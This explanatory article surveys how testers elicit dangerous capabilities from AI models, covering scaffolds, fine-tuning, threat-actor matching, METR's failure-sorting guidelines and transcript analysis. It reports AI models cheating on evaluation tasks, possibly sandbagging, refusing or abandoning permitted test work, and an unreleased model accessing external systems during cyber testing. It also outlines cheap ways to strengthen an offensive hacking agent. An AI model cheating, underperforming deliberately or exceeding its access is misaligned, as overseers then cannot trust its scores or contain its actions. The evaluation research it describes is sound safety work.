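# Eliciting dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations: tools, retrieval, scaffolds and the case for thoroughness

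## What elicitation is and why a bare model's score can mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run these evaluations on large language models, mostly on biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and tasks that a model carries out on its own. A model's score depends heavily on the wording of the instructions, the tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets and any further training on the task. Elicitation is the work testers do on a trained model to bring out its best performance on a test, and much of it involves adjusting these factors. Testers who skip it get the score of the bare model, which receives one question and writes one answer, but people who mean to misuse a model have little reason to use it that way.

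### What the test decides

The large developers have published safety policies that tie protective measures to capability thresholds. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit evaluator METR, most of these policies describe capability levels that would pose severe risk, and developers use evaluations to check whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

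Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from closed-off research to use by employees, and from there to the public. Under both the framework and the review, somebody has to judge what the model can do, and evaluations supply much of the evidence.

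An evaluation can report a capability that the model lacks or miss one that it has. The first error leads the developer to build safeguards too early and perhaps delay a release. That is a real loss, since OpenAI expects some of the most transformative benefits of AI to come from the same capabilities that it tracks as dangerous, but later tests can correct the mistake. Missing a capability is worse, because the developer releases the model under protections meant for a weaker one, and the first people to find the capability may be those who intend to use it. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot take them back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers run elicitation tests before release wherever they will have no control afterwards.

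OpenAI's handling of its model Astra fits this asymmetry. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra did well enough in preliminary evaluations in August that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Before reaching a final finding, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. But pausing on doubt protects only if the tests are good enough to raise the doubt, because a poorly elicited model scores low and gives its developer no reason to pause.

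More trials do not fix this. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester counts the successes in *n* independent attempts and asks whether they justify concluding that the model's true success rate *p* is below a safety threshold *p*₀. A model whose success rate is exactly *p*₀ fails every attempt with probability (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ, so a tester who sees no successes and wants 95% confidence needs (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. That takes 299 straight failures for a threshold of 1% and 2,995 for a threshold of 0.1%. But *p* is the model's success rate in one set-up, so 300 failures without a code interpreter limit only its success rate without one.

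### Two definitions and a gap

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines "model elicitation" as technical work "to systematically enhance a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so that testers can accurately measure the full range that someone could likely attain. (Propensities are a model's tendencies; affordances are what its surroundings allow it to do.) *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes experiments that, after training, "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities.

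The two verbs differ in that a better prompt may unlock an ability the model already had, whereas a web browser adds one it lacked. The difference hardly matters for a risk assessment, because a criminal can use the model and a browser together, and both definitions cover that combination.

Under-elicitation is testing that stops short of the performance others could get from the same model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that a specified further effort would reach. A gap of twenty points can't be interpreted unless the tester says whether that effort was a week of prompt-writing or a month of training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is a claim about one testing configuration. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* goes further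 and calls capability "elicited, not intrinsic". That seems too strong, since the trained weights surely limit what any amount of elicitation can reach. Even without that claim, the paper's practical conclusion holds that a developer's score is a lower bound on what others can get from the model, provided that the passes are genuine and the model did not see the answers in training.

### The methods

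**Prompting** is the oldest method and needs the fewest resources. A tester can include a few solved examples in the instructions (few-shot prompting), ask the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), or tell it to plan and split the task into parts. These techniques made a large difference with the models of 2022. They make less difference now, at least in mathematics and logic, where most of the evidence comes from. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that the 2024 models it tested did significantly better than GPT-4 only when given a plain question with no examples, apparently because some of them had begun to reason step by step without being told to. Developers then began training models explicitly to reason before responding, and two such models came close to a perfect score on the same logic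 test.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts on school mathematics problems across three generations of models and found that the benefit of an elaborate prompt depended on how able the model already was. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that step-by-step instructions now interfere with how reasoning models work, and observes that evaluators still use them as standard on new releases. A tester who reuses the prompt that worked best on last year's model may therefore be underestimating this year's model. Running the test with and without that prompt is an easy way to check.

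**Code execution** lets the model write a program, which a computer runs before returning the output to the model. The UK institute mentions a command line and a Python interpreter. Running code gives the model exact results for calculations it would otherwise have to do in text.

**Search and retrieval** fetch documents from the web or a chosen library and place them in the model's input. They help with facts too recent or too obscure for the model to have learned in training.

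A **scaffold**, also called a harness, is the software around a model that lets it act in steps, call tools and manage its memory. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. The choice of scaffold can change a finding. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI gives the example of GPT-5.5, whose measured performance on simulated computer networks differed materially depending on the scaffold.

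**Repeated attempts** help because a model rarely answers the same way twice. If each attempt independently succeeds one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in twelve is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Counting any success as a pass suits tasks where the attacker can easily check results and failures have minor consequences. For other tasks, the tester needs a way to choose one answer, such as a majority vote or a second model that rates the candidates.

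**Several models working together** can criticise one another's drafts, debate an answer, or divide a job into parts. Like repeated attempts and most scaffolds, they use more inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task.

**Fine-tuning** changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Testers use it to teach the model a skill or how to use a tool. Developers use it to make a helpful-only model, which follows instructions, including harmful ones, because a refusal on a test looks like inability. Fine-tuning is among the techniques named in the EU Code but is not on the UK institute's published list.

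Elicitation practice varies between companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, compares what eight companies reported for their models of that year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several methods, although OpenAI did not specify which GPT-5 evaluations had used some of them. The table lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Outsiders cannot interpret a low score when a company reports nothing about elicitation, though the company may still have done some.

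### One task in three set-ups

In an invented, harmless task, someone gives a model a file of daily rainfall from 40 weather stations over ten years, about 146,000 readings, and asks which station's average rose most between the first five years and the last five. The file is flawed because one station switched from inches to millimetres at the halfway point.

The bare model can only read and write text. Even if the whole file fits into its input, it would have to add up tens of thousands of numbers in writing. It will probably describe a sensible method and then name a station based on little evidence.

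With a code interpreter, the same model can write a short program that calculates the averages exactly. The averages are still misleading, because the station that changed units tops the list with an apparent rise of about twenty-five-fold. If the model can run only one program before it must answer, it will name that station.

In a scaffold, the model receives the result and can continue working. It can print the raw readings for the suspicious station, find the jump, convert the units and run the program again. On a longer job, the scaffold would also store notes so the model didn't lose track of the stations it had already checked.

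The weights are the same in all three attempts. A tester who marks only final answers records two failures and then a success. If the tester had stopped after the second failure, they would naturally have concluded that code execution made no difference to this task.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such methods on a common scale. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. If adding the method raises the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of *C′* to reach that higher score, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

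In one of their cases, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 candidate solutions to each mathematical word problem, and a fine-tuned "verifier" picked the best. This combination beat a 175-billion-parameter model that answered without a verifier and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, as a multiple |
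|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no significant gain on translation | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning to browse the web | More than 13 on answering questions | About 0.01% | 1 |
| Few-shot prompting | More than 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 or more on several tests; less on others | None | About 10 |
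| Agent scaffold that searches over possible actions | More than 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 |

Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a web summary of the paper, gives the range as "5 to 20x" in its subtitle and as 5 to 30 further down. UK AISI's page on elicitation still cites 5 to 20.

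That range describes GPT-3, PaLM and their contemporaries, and there is no sound way to extend it to later models. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They compared scores from other people's papers, which often yielded only a lower bound on the gain, and they declined to extrapolate to larger models because a gain can grow or shrink with scale. Some baselines also inflated the gains. For example, the largest PaLM model had too little training for its size, so extra compute improved scores less than it should have, and chain-of-thought prompting looked better by comparison. Data from other models gave much smaller gains. In one mathematics case, a fitted curve produced a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues took implausible values like this as a sign that the curve was wrong.

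Present models are already trained to follow instructions and reason step by step, so the baseline has moved too, and part of what counted as a gain in 2023 is now in the bare score. The measure also fails for agents. No amount of extra training compute lets a model without tools run code or browse the web, so *C′* does not exist. Today's gain from a clever prompt might well be below five, and the gain from a scaffold may be impossible to state, though scaffolds matter a great deal in cyberattack and autonomous operation.

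The point about cost has held up better. If fine-tuning for a new tool takes a thousandth of the original training compute, people who could never train a frontier model can still improve one, even after testing ends. Davidson and colleagues advise testers to use the best available methods but treat the result as a lower bound. They also suggest a safety margin for later improvements, so that protective measures start before a model reaches a concerning level of capability.

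### When has a tester tried enough?

Testers cannot try every way of eliciting a capability, so they have to decide when to stop and defend that decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded company policies partly on whether they show that elicitation in testing matches the efforts of potential threat actors, the people or groups who would misuse the model. One policy named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools but got half marks, because it offered no evidence that these were enough and did not connect them to anything a misuser might do. Guidance is growing, and NAAIMES (2026), the best-practice document of an international network, singles out elicitation as a subject for third-party evaluators.

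There are four main answers to when a tester may claim to have tried enough. The first, which the EU Code requires of its signatories, is that testers should at least match the elicitation that the relevant threat actors could manage. The second is that testers should fix the failures that are easy to fix, then add a safety margin for what others may find later. The third, which is more expensive, is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, so that the score approaches the worst case. The fourth is that no test finds a model's maximum performance, because performance can keep rising with more inference compute, so testers should report how far they went without claiming to have found the maximum.

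## The view that testers should match the threat actor

The first answer is that testers should match the effort of whoever might misuse the model. A developer tests for cyberattack skills because somebody might use the model to attack a network, and the damage depends on what that person can get the model to do. Suppose a model produces working attacks only after specialists spend a month fine-tuning it. If the attackers in the scenario have no such specialists, or can't access the weights, a score from the fine-tuned model overstates the danger. But a tester who only wrote a few prompts will understate the danger if the attackers have both the specialists and the weights.

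Let *p*(*e*) be the model's success rate at elicitation effort *e*, and let *a* be the effort that a certain kind of actor can manage. The risk from such actors is roughly their number, times the chance that each one tries, times *p*(*a*), times the harm from a success. A test at effort *e* measures *p*(*e*), so unless *e* is close to *a*, the risk estimate combines one group's size and likelihood of trying with a different group's success rate.

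The same applies to testers' own knowledge. If an experienced biologist writes the prompts and discards the wrong answers, the test measures what a biologist can do with the model, which is a poor guide to what a beginner could do.

Matching the threat actor also gives testers a stopping point, which they lack if they have to find the model's maximum performance. Outsiders can dispute the attacker's assumed budget without rerunning the test.

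### What the EU Code asks for

The clearest official version of the standard is in Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code's chapter on the most advanced models, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The appendix mentions fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolding and tools.

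It then sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. They must also match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolding and tools. That context covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers systems people already build around similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out similar use of its own model.

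So the Code treats matching as a minimum and also requires state-of-the-art techniques. The glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. In a scenario where the threat actor is a beginner, a company that used only a beginner's methods could meet the matching duty and still breach the broader requirement. A recital does allow a less advanced technique where it can conclusively rule out the risk. But the Code guards mainly against scores that are too low, and Appendix 3.2 hardly addresses the worry about overstating risk, which is half of the case for matching.

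The Code describes people who might steal a model much more exactly than people who might misuse one. Its glossary defines the "non-state external threats" to a company's security as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major attack infrastructure of their own but no existing access to the target. Appendix 3.2 gives no such figures for misuse actors, although Appendix 3.4 suggests giving testers at least 20 business days. The developer therefore decides how capable the misuse actor is, and a developer that assumes a weak one has less elicitation to do.

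### What companies have committed to

When METR compared three early company policies, it listed "Full Capability Elicitation during Evaluations" as one of their common themes, a phrase that does not mention attackers. Several later policies connect elicitation with attackers, though mostly in general terms.

According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 text treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The *Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories, including long-range autonomy and sandbagging, for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026, so this wording may change.

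The non-profit SaferAI graded such commitments on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. For full marks on matching threat actors, a company must explain why its methods put an upper bound on what those actors could get from the model with their resources. It must also give details, such as how much compute it uses for fine-tuning. A neighbouring criterion covers how often the company promises to retest, which matters because attackers' methods improve after a release.

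| Company | Justifies that elicitation matches threat actors | Commits to regular retesting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% |
| Magic | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI | 0% | 0% |

SaferAI gave OpenAI its high score for outlining several elicitation strategies with nuance and expertise. Anthropic and Microsoft both accepted that testers need to match realistic attackers, and both listed methods, but neither gave quantities. Microsoft promised to retest at least every six months to take account of progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's half marks put it level with G42 and Meta. (SaferAI helped write G42's framework.)

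SaferAI's 75% score for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished its assessment, so the score doesn't cover the new policy. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommended that Anthropic reverse changes it had made in version 3. The index also credited Anthropic's practice, rather than its policy, with "strong elicitation" in tests of autonomous research and scheming.

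SaferAI scored only written commitments, so its scores can overstate what a company does. It points out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although the company's framework had promised to share evaluation results. The scores can also understate a company's work if it tests well but writes little down. Nor does a high score mean that the policy is specific. OpenAI's framework got 90%, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that it does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations. The two assessments are compatible, since a company can list good elicitation strategies without saying which tests it will use them on. But an outsider could not tell from the 90% how many attempts the model gets or how much anyone may spend on fine-tuning it.

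### An attacker with $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker with a fixed computing budget could achieve. The attacker could use eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, costing less than $36. The attacker had no help from experts or a stronger model, so every improvement had to come from the model's own attempts.

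The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download, in an existing scaffold for capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles where the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The main set came from a competition for high-school students. The researchers removed ten unsolvable puzzles, kept 54 for practice and held back 36 for the test. The starting agent had an average success rate of 58% on a single attempt, with up to 20 rounds of interaction.

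Wei and colleagues then tried five ways of spending the computing time:

- They gave the agent more attempts at each puzzle. This helped a good deal at first and then less and less.
- They allowed more rounds within an attempt. This also helped, although the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.
- After a failure, they had the model read its own record of the attempt and rewrite the task prompt for the next one.
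- They fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs on the practice puzzles. Five passes through this small set improved its results on the test puzzles. Ten passes made its answers less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts.
- They had the model redesign the agent's workflow, using scores on the practice puzzles as a guide. Results improved overall but jumped around a lot from one design to the next.

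Within the eight hours, the best method raised performance by more than 40% relative to the starting agent, which works out to a success rate above 0.81. Rewriting the prompt was the most cost-effective method. It needed only one extra step per attempt and worked better than retrying.

Part of the gain comes from how the researchers counted. The baseline is one attempt, while the best results allow several and count any success. That suits an attack on a program the attacker has copied to their own computer and can reset after every failure. It doesn't suit an attack on a login page that locks the account after a few failures. There, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, by fine-tuning it or redesigning the workflow, and neither improves it much in eight hours. So the same attacker with the same budget is more dangerous against some targets than others, and a tester has to specify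 the target as well.

The 40% figure won't apply to current models. It comes from one mid-sized model and 36 school-level puzzles, each worth almost three percentage points. A model that already solves nearly all of them has little room to improve. Real attackers could also do more than the one in the study. Wei and colleagues mention web browsing, prompts corrected by hand and reinforcement learning.

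The study's method is more useful than the figure it reports. The researchers checked seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's tests of o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some had allowed a dozen attempts or more, but none had rewritten prompts after failures, trained the model on its own successes or let it redesign the workflow, though someone with $36 could have done any of these.

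### Describing an actor

A tester has to specify more than the threat actor's compute. UK AISI notes that malicious actors also differ in their skill at applying elicitation techniques and in their expertise in the subject, which they need to write prompts and judge the answers. Money, time and access to the weights matter too. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model freely, while everyone else depends on what the developer sells.

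Companies already describe actors when they define their capability thresholds. OpenAI's biology and chemistry threshold refers to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Amazon's cyberattack threshold gives the example of a person with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes an emerging consensus that a model crosses the threshold when it meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skilled actors would otherwise need. These descriptions are mostly about skill, so a tester can't use them to set a token budget (the most text a model may read and write in one attempt).

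An invented example shows what a fuller description would involve. The novice works alone for three months, has €500 to spend and uses a public chat product. The funded team has ten professionals and €1 million, like the security adversary in the Code, and works for six months. It has the model's weights, either because the developer published them or because someone stole them. The team sets aside €250,000 for computation, half for running the model and half for training it.

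Suppose the novice and the team both pay €10 per million tokens. If the novice spreads €500 over 100 attempts, each attempt gets €5, or 500,000 tokens. The team has €125,000 for running the model. If it makes five attempts at each of 50 tasks, each of the 250 attempts gets €500, or 50 million tokens. The team's other €125,000 buys about 28,000 hours on a chip at €4.50 an hour, which is roughly the rate in the study by Wei and colleagues if a euro is treated as a dollar. That is about 3,500 times as much chip time as the attacker in that study had.

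| | Novice | Funded team |
|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | Basic technical background | Professional |
| Machine-learning skill | None | Enough to train a model and build a scaffold |
| Access | Public chat product | Weights |
| Tools the test should include | Those in the product, such as search and code execution | Specialist software and a custom scaffold, perhaps with several agents |
| Token budget per attempt | 500,000 | 50 million |
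| Choosing among answers | Only by checks a beginner could make | By expert review or automatic checks |
| Fine-tuning | None of their own | Up to about 28,000 chip-hours |

Even the novice has tools, because ordinary products come with them, so a test of the bare model would understate what either actor could do. The row on choosing among answers matters whenever a tester gives the model several attempts and counts it as successful if any one of them works. The professionals could often recognise the good answer, but the novice could do so only where it is obvious whether an answer works, as when a program either runs or doesn't. The novice may also have found a way online to get around the model's refusals, in which case the tester should use a helpful-only version even though the novice couldn't have made one.

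The hundredfold difference in token budgets depends on guesses about how many attempts each actor makes and how the team divides its money. A tester who doubts those guesses can plot the score against spending instead. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts a challenge as solved at a given budget only if the agent spent no more than that on tokens. Success on its attack challenges rose steadily with spending. Readers can use such a curve to find the score at the budget of whichever attacker worries them. However, the curve accounts only for money, so a beginner and an expert with €500 each would need separate curves.

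### Actors who differ and share their tools

Since a model faces many kinds of attackers at once, the standard must specify which one testers should match. The strongest is often the wrong choice. A government weapons laboratory could probably get more out of a model than anyone else, but it needs one least. People with moderate skills could do little harm without help, and there are many more of them, so a model may increase the risk from them more.

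A more serious problem is that sharing lets people use elicitation methods they couldn't develop themselves. One skilled person can publish a scaffold, a fine-tuned model or a prompt that gets around refusals, and thousands of others can download it. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the model rewrote its own prompts, so nobody had to publish anything. The novice's machine-learning skill is therefore the wrong level for testers to match. A better rule would be to match the domain skill and money of the person in the scenario, but the elicitation skill of the most capable person likely to share their work. For most scenarios this brings the tester close to the state of the art, which may be the best argument for having both requirements in Appendix 3.2.

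Threat actors also become more capable after the test. In the invented example, a tenfold fall in token prices would raise the novice's budget from 500,000 tokens per attempt to 5 million, even if the novice's skills stayed the same. A tester who matched last year's attacker has to test again or leave a safety margin. SaferAI found that ten of the twelve companies did little or nothing to track changes outside the model, such as the abilities of threat actors or the falling cost of elicitation. The exceptions were Google DeepMind and Meta, and Meta's policy recognises that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. OpenAI scored 90% for matching and 0% for retesting, but a justification written at release is a poor guide to attackers two years later. The problem is worse when weights are published, because the original test would have had to match everyone who might use the model for as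 long as copies exist.

Testers also know very little about how real attackers elicit capabilities from models. Any description of an actor is therefore partly a guess, and the company making it has a commercial reason to underestimate the actor. This would be less of a problem if the Code gave figures for misuse actors, as it does for thieves. The figures might be wrong, but they would be the same for every company, and regulators could correct them.

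### Risks without an outside actor

Matching testers to the threat actor fits least well where the danger is that a model acts on its own or speeds up AI research inside the company that built it. For example, Amazon's cyber threshold describes a moderately skilled attacker, but its threshold for automated AI research describes a system that can replace human researchers and includes no attacker.

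Such risks can arise before release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that one of OpenAI's unreleased models had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the company's incident with the software platform Hugging Face as one reason for strengthening safeguards at every stage of training. Nobody had to steal or misuse a model for this to happen, so testers could not have used a criminal's budget to decide how much effort to put into elicitation.

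The second minimum in Appendix 3.2 partly addresses this by calling for testers to match the model's expected use, whether or not anyone means harm. For a model used inside the company that developed it, that would mean matching the scaffolds, tools and computing budgets of the company's own researchers. However, the Code's timing weakens this, because a full assessment is due at least before a model goes on the market, while the lighter tests companies run during development need not follow Appendix 3.

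This standard would also take a lot of time and money to meet. A company's researchers may spend months improving how a model works on their projects, and few outside attackers could match their skill or computing budget. An evaluation team with a few weeks and a general-purpose scaffold would be testing a weaker system than the one its colleagues use every day.

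## The view that testers should repair easy failures and add a safety margin

A small evaluation team can't repeat months of a company's engineering, but it can often see why a model failed and judge whether more engineering would have helped. The second answer is therefore that testers should do a moderate amount of work on the model, correct the failures that anyone could easily fix, and add a margin to the score for improvements that would take longer. The fullest version of this approach is a set of guidelines METR wrote in 2024, mainly for tests of whether a model can act autonomously. The aim is to estimate what someone could get the model to do with moderate further effort, without testers having to do all of that work themselves.

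### METR's procedure

Testers begin with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and giving it the best scaffold they have. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands, and manage tasks too long to fit in its context window. If testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever scores highest. A new model shouldn't be noticeably worse at these basics than the previous generation.

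Testers need two sets of tasks. They run the model on the development set, find out what went wrong, improve the prompts, tools or training, and try again. They keep the test set for the final score, because a scaffold tuned on the tasks used for scoring may work only on those tasks. Testers can stop making improvements once they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can also stop after tackling the five biggest causes of failure.

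The guidelines sort failures into three kinds:

| Kind | Can testers fix it? | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Yes, with a small fix that works on nearly all tasks | A refusal; a bug that cuts off the instructions; an unchecked answer with most of the token budget left | Correct it |
| Tradeoff | Yes for this task, but the fix may cause trouble on others | Checking each step so carefully that the tokens run out; a browsing tool that misreads certain websites | Correct it, or work on it in development and then let it stand |
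| Real | No obvious fix | Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept; trouble using information from earlier in the task | Let it stand |

METR classes a model's failure to estimate how many tokens its plans will use as real if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates. The failure may be spurious if the model always errs in the same direction, because one sentence in the prompt could correct it.

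Testers can correct a failure on the test set by fixing the cause and running the task again, by patching the problem and letting the model continue, or by counting the run as a success.

Testers also look for warning signs in the results. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while success on very hard ones may mean that a lucky guess is enough to pass them. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the scaffold fits the development tasks too closely. If the total score falls after testers exclude or repeat runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. To check the whole procedure, testers apply it to a reference model such as GPT-4 and see whether the score is about what they would expect.

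In their final report, testers explain every test run that fell short of the best score. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that they believe the safety margin is sufficient. METR does not expect them to rule out that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, and someone would compare the projected performance with the actual performance.

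The best argument for this approach is that it uses what testers already know. If a model fails because it refuses, testers don't need to spend weeks removing the refusals to learn that a little fine-tuning would probably do it. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. But saving this time depends on sorting the failures correctly, and METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not run a full evaluation this way, or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural groups that respond to elicitation as expected.

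### Forty runs and a threshold

In an invented example, a developer must add safeguards if a model succeeds in at least 60% of test runs. The model succeeds in 14 of 40 runs. Of the 26 failures, 8 are spurious failures, 6 are tradeoff failures and 12 are real failures.

| Failures the tester corrects | Score if each counts as a success | Score if repeated runs succeed as often as unaffected ones |
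|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Spurious | 55% | 44% |
| Spurious and tradeoffs | 70% | 54% |

If the tester counts spurious failures as successes, the model scores 22 out of 40 (55%) and the developer needs no new safeguards. Counting tradeoffs as well raises the score to 28 out of 40 (70%), which is over the threshold, so new safeguards are needed. The guidelines permit both choices, but the tester should decide during development, before seeing the test results, how to treat tradeoffs.

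The last column shows that the method of correction also matters. A model that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Excluding the 8 spurious failures, 14 of the remaining 32 runs succeeded, or 44%. If the tester fixes the refusals and repeats those 8 runs, they may succeed at about the same rate. Counting all 8 as successes is quicker and gives a higher score, which is safer if the purpose is to avoid missing a capability.

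Whether tradeoffs should count depends on the danger. An attacker with one target needs a fix for only one task and won't care if it makes the model worse at everything else, so 70% seems the better estimate for misuse. A model working on its own across many kinds of tasks would need fixes that don't interfere with one another, so the case for counting some tradeoffs is stronger there.

Forty runs are also too few to establish whether a score near the threshold is above or below it. The 95% confidence interval around 55% runs from about 40% to 70%. Under METR's example evaluation protocol, a developer whose safety argument needs 95% confidence must run the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. If the score stayed at 55%, the developer would need about 380 independent runs to bring the top of the interval below 60%.

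### What testers find in the transcripts

To sort failures, testers have to read transcripts, which record what a model wrote, which tools it called and what those tools returned. In October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, which had each attempted each of 71 security puzzles ten times. The newest model from each of two anonymous developers solved 55% of the puzzles at least once.

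One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were refusals, which it usually submitted through the answer tool. Its successor, B5, gave a standard refusal in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

Other models gave up gradually. After an initial attempt, they declared the puzzle impossible, asked the user for help or wrote instructions for the user to carry out. In a sample of ten unsolved puzzles, such statements appeared in 20% to 60% of three models' messages. The same three called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the scaffold was designed for a call in every message. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though the institute had set it to "high".

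Under METR's guidelines, refusing, giving up early and waiting for a human are all spurious failures. The UK AI Security Institute did not fix these failures and repeat the runs, so it could not tell whether the models would have solved more puzzles, though it thought B4 might have done much better. The newest models rarely set off the automated checks for giving up, so this problem may be becoming less common, but B5's policy warnings show that newer models can still have other problems.

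These failures are hard to find automatically. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe a cybersecurity evaluation with unexpectedly low scores. They searched the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" and found a few refusals. Reading by hand turned up others with none of those words, because models refuse in many ways. A second language model can search by meaning, but people still need to check its results. Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the model may have found a shortcut.

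The computing cost is manageable. The UK institute paid about £30 to check 90 long transcripts for one type of statement, so checking all 6,390 at that rate would cost about £2,100. Deciding whether a failure is spurious takes more work, because it means predicting whether a small fix would have helped. The only sure way to confirm this is to make the fix and rerun the task. That is fairly easy for a broken tool, but for subtler problems it removes much of the saving the method was meant to provide. Testers who skip this step are relying on their experience with earlier models.

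### When cheating counts

Errors can raise a score as well as lower it. METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows both effects. METR measured the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The main estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

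When METR left out seven tasks it had found faulty, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. It had also marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes while keeping the faulty tasks gave about 3 hours 50 minutes. Making both changes gave 5 hours 15 minutes, nearly double the main estimate. METR's conclusion stayed the same because even the highest figure was far below the level it considered dangerous.

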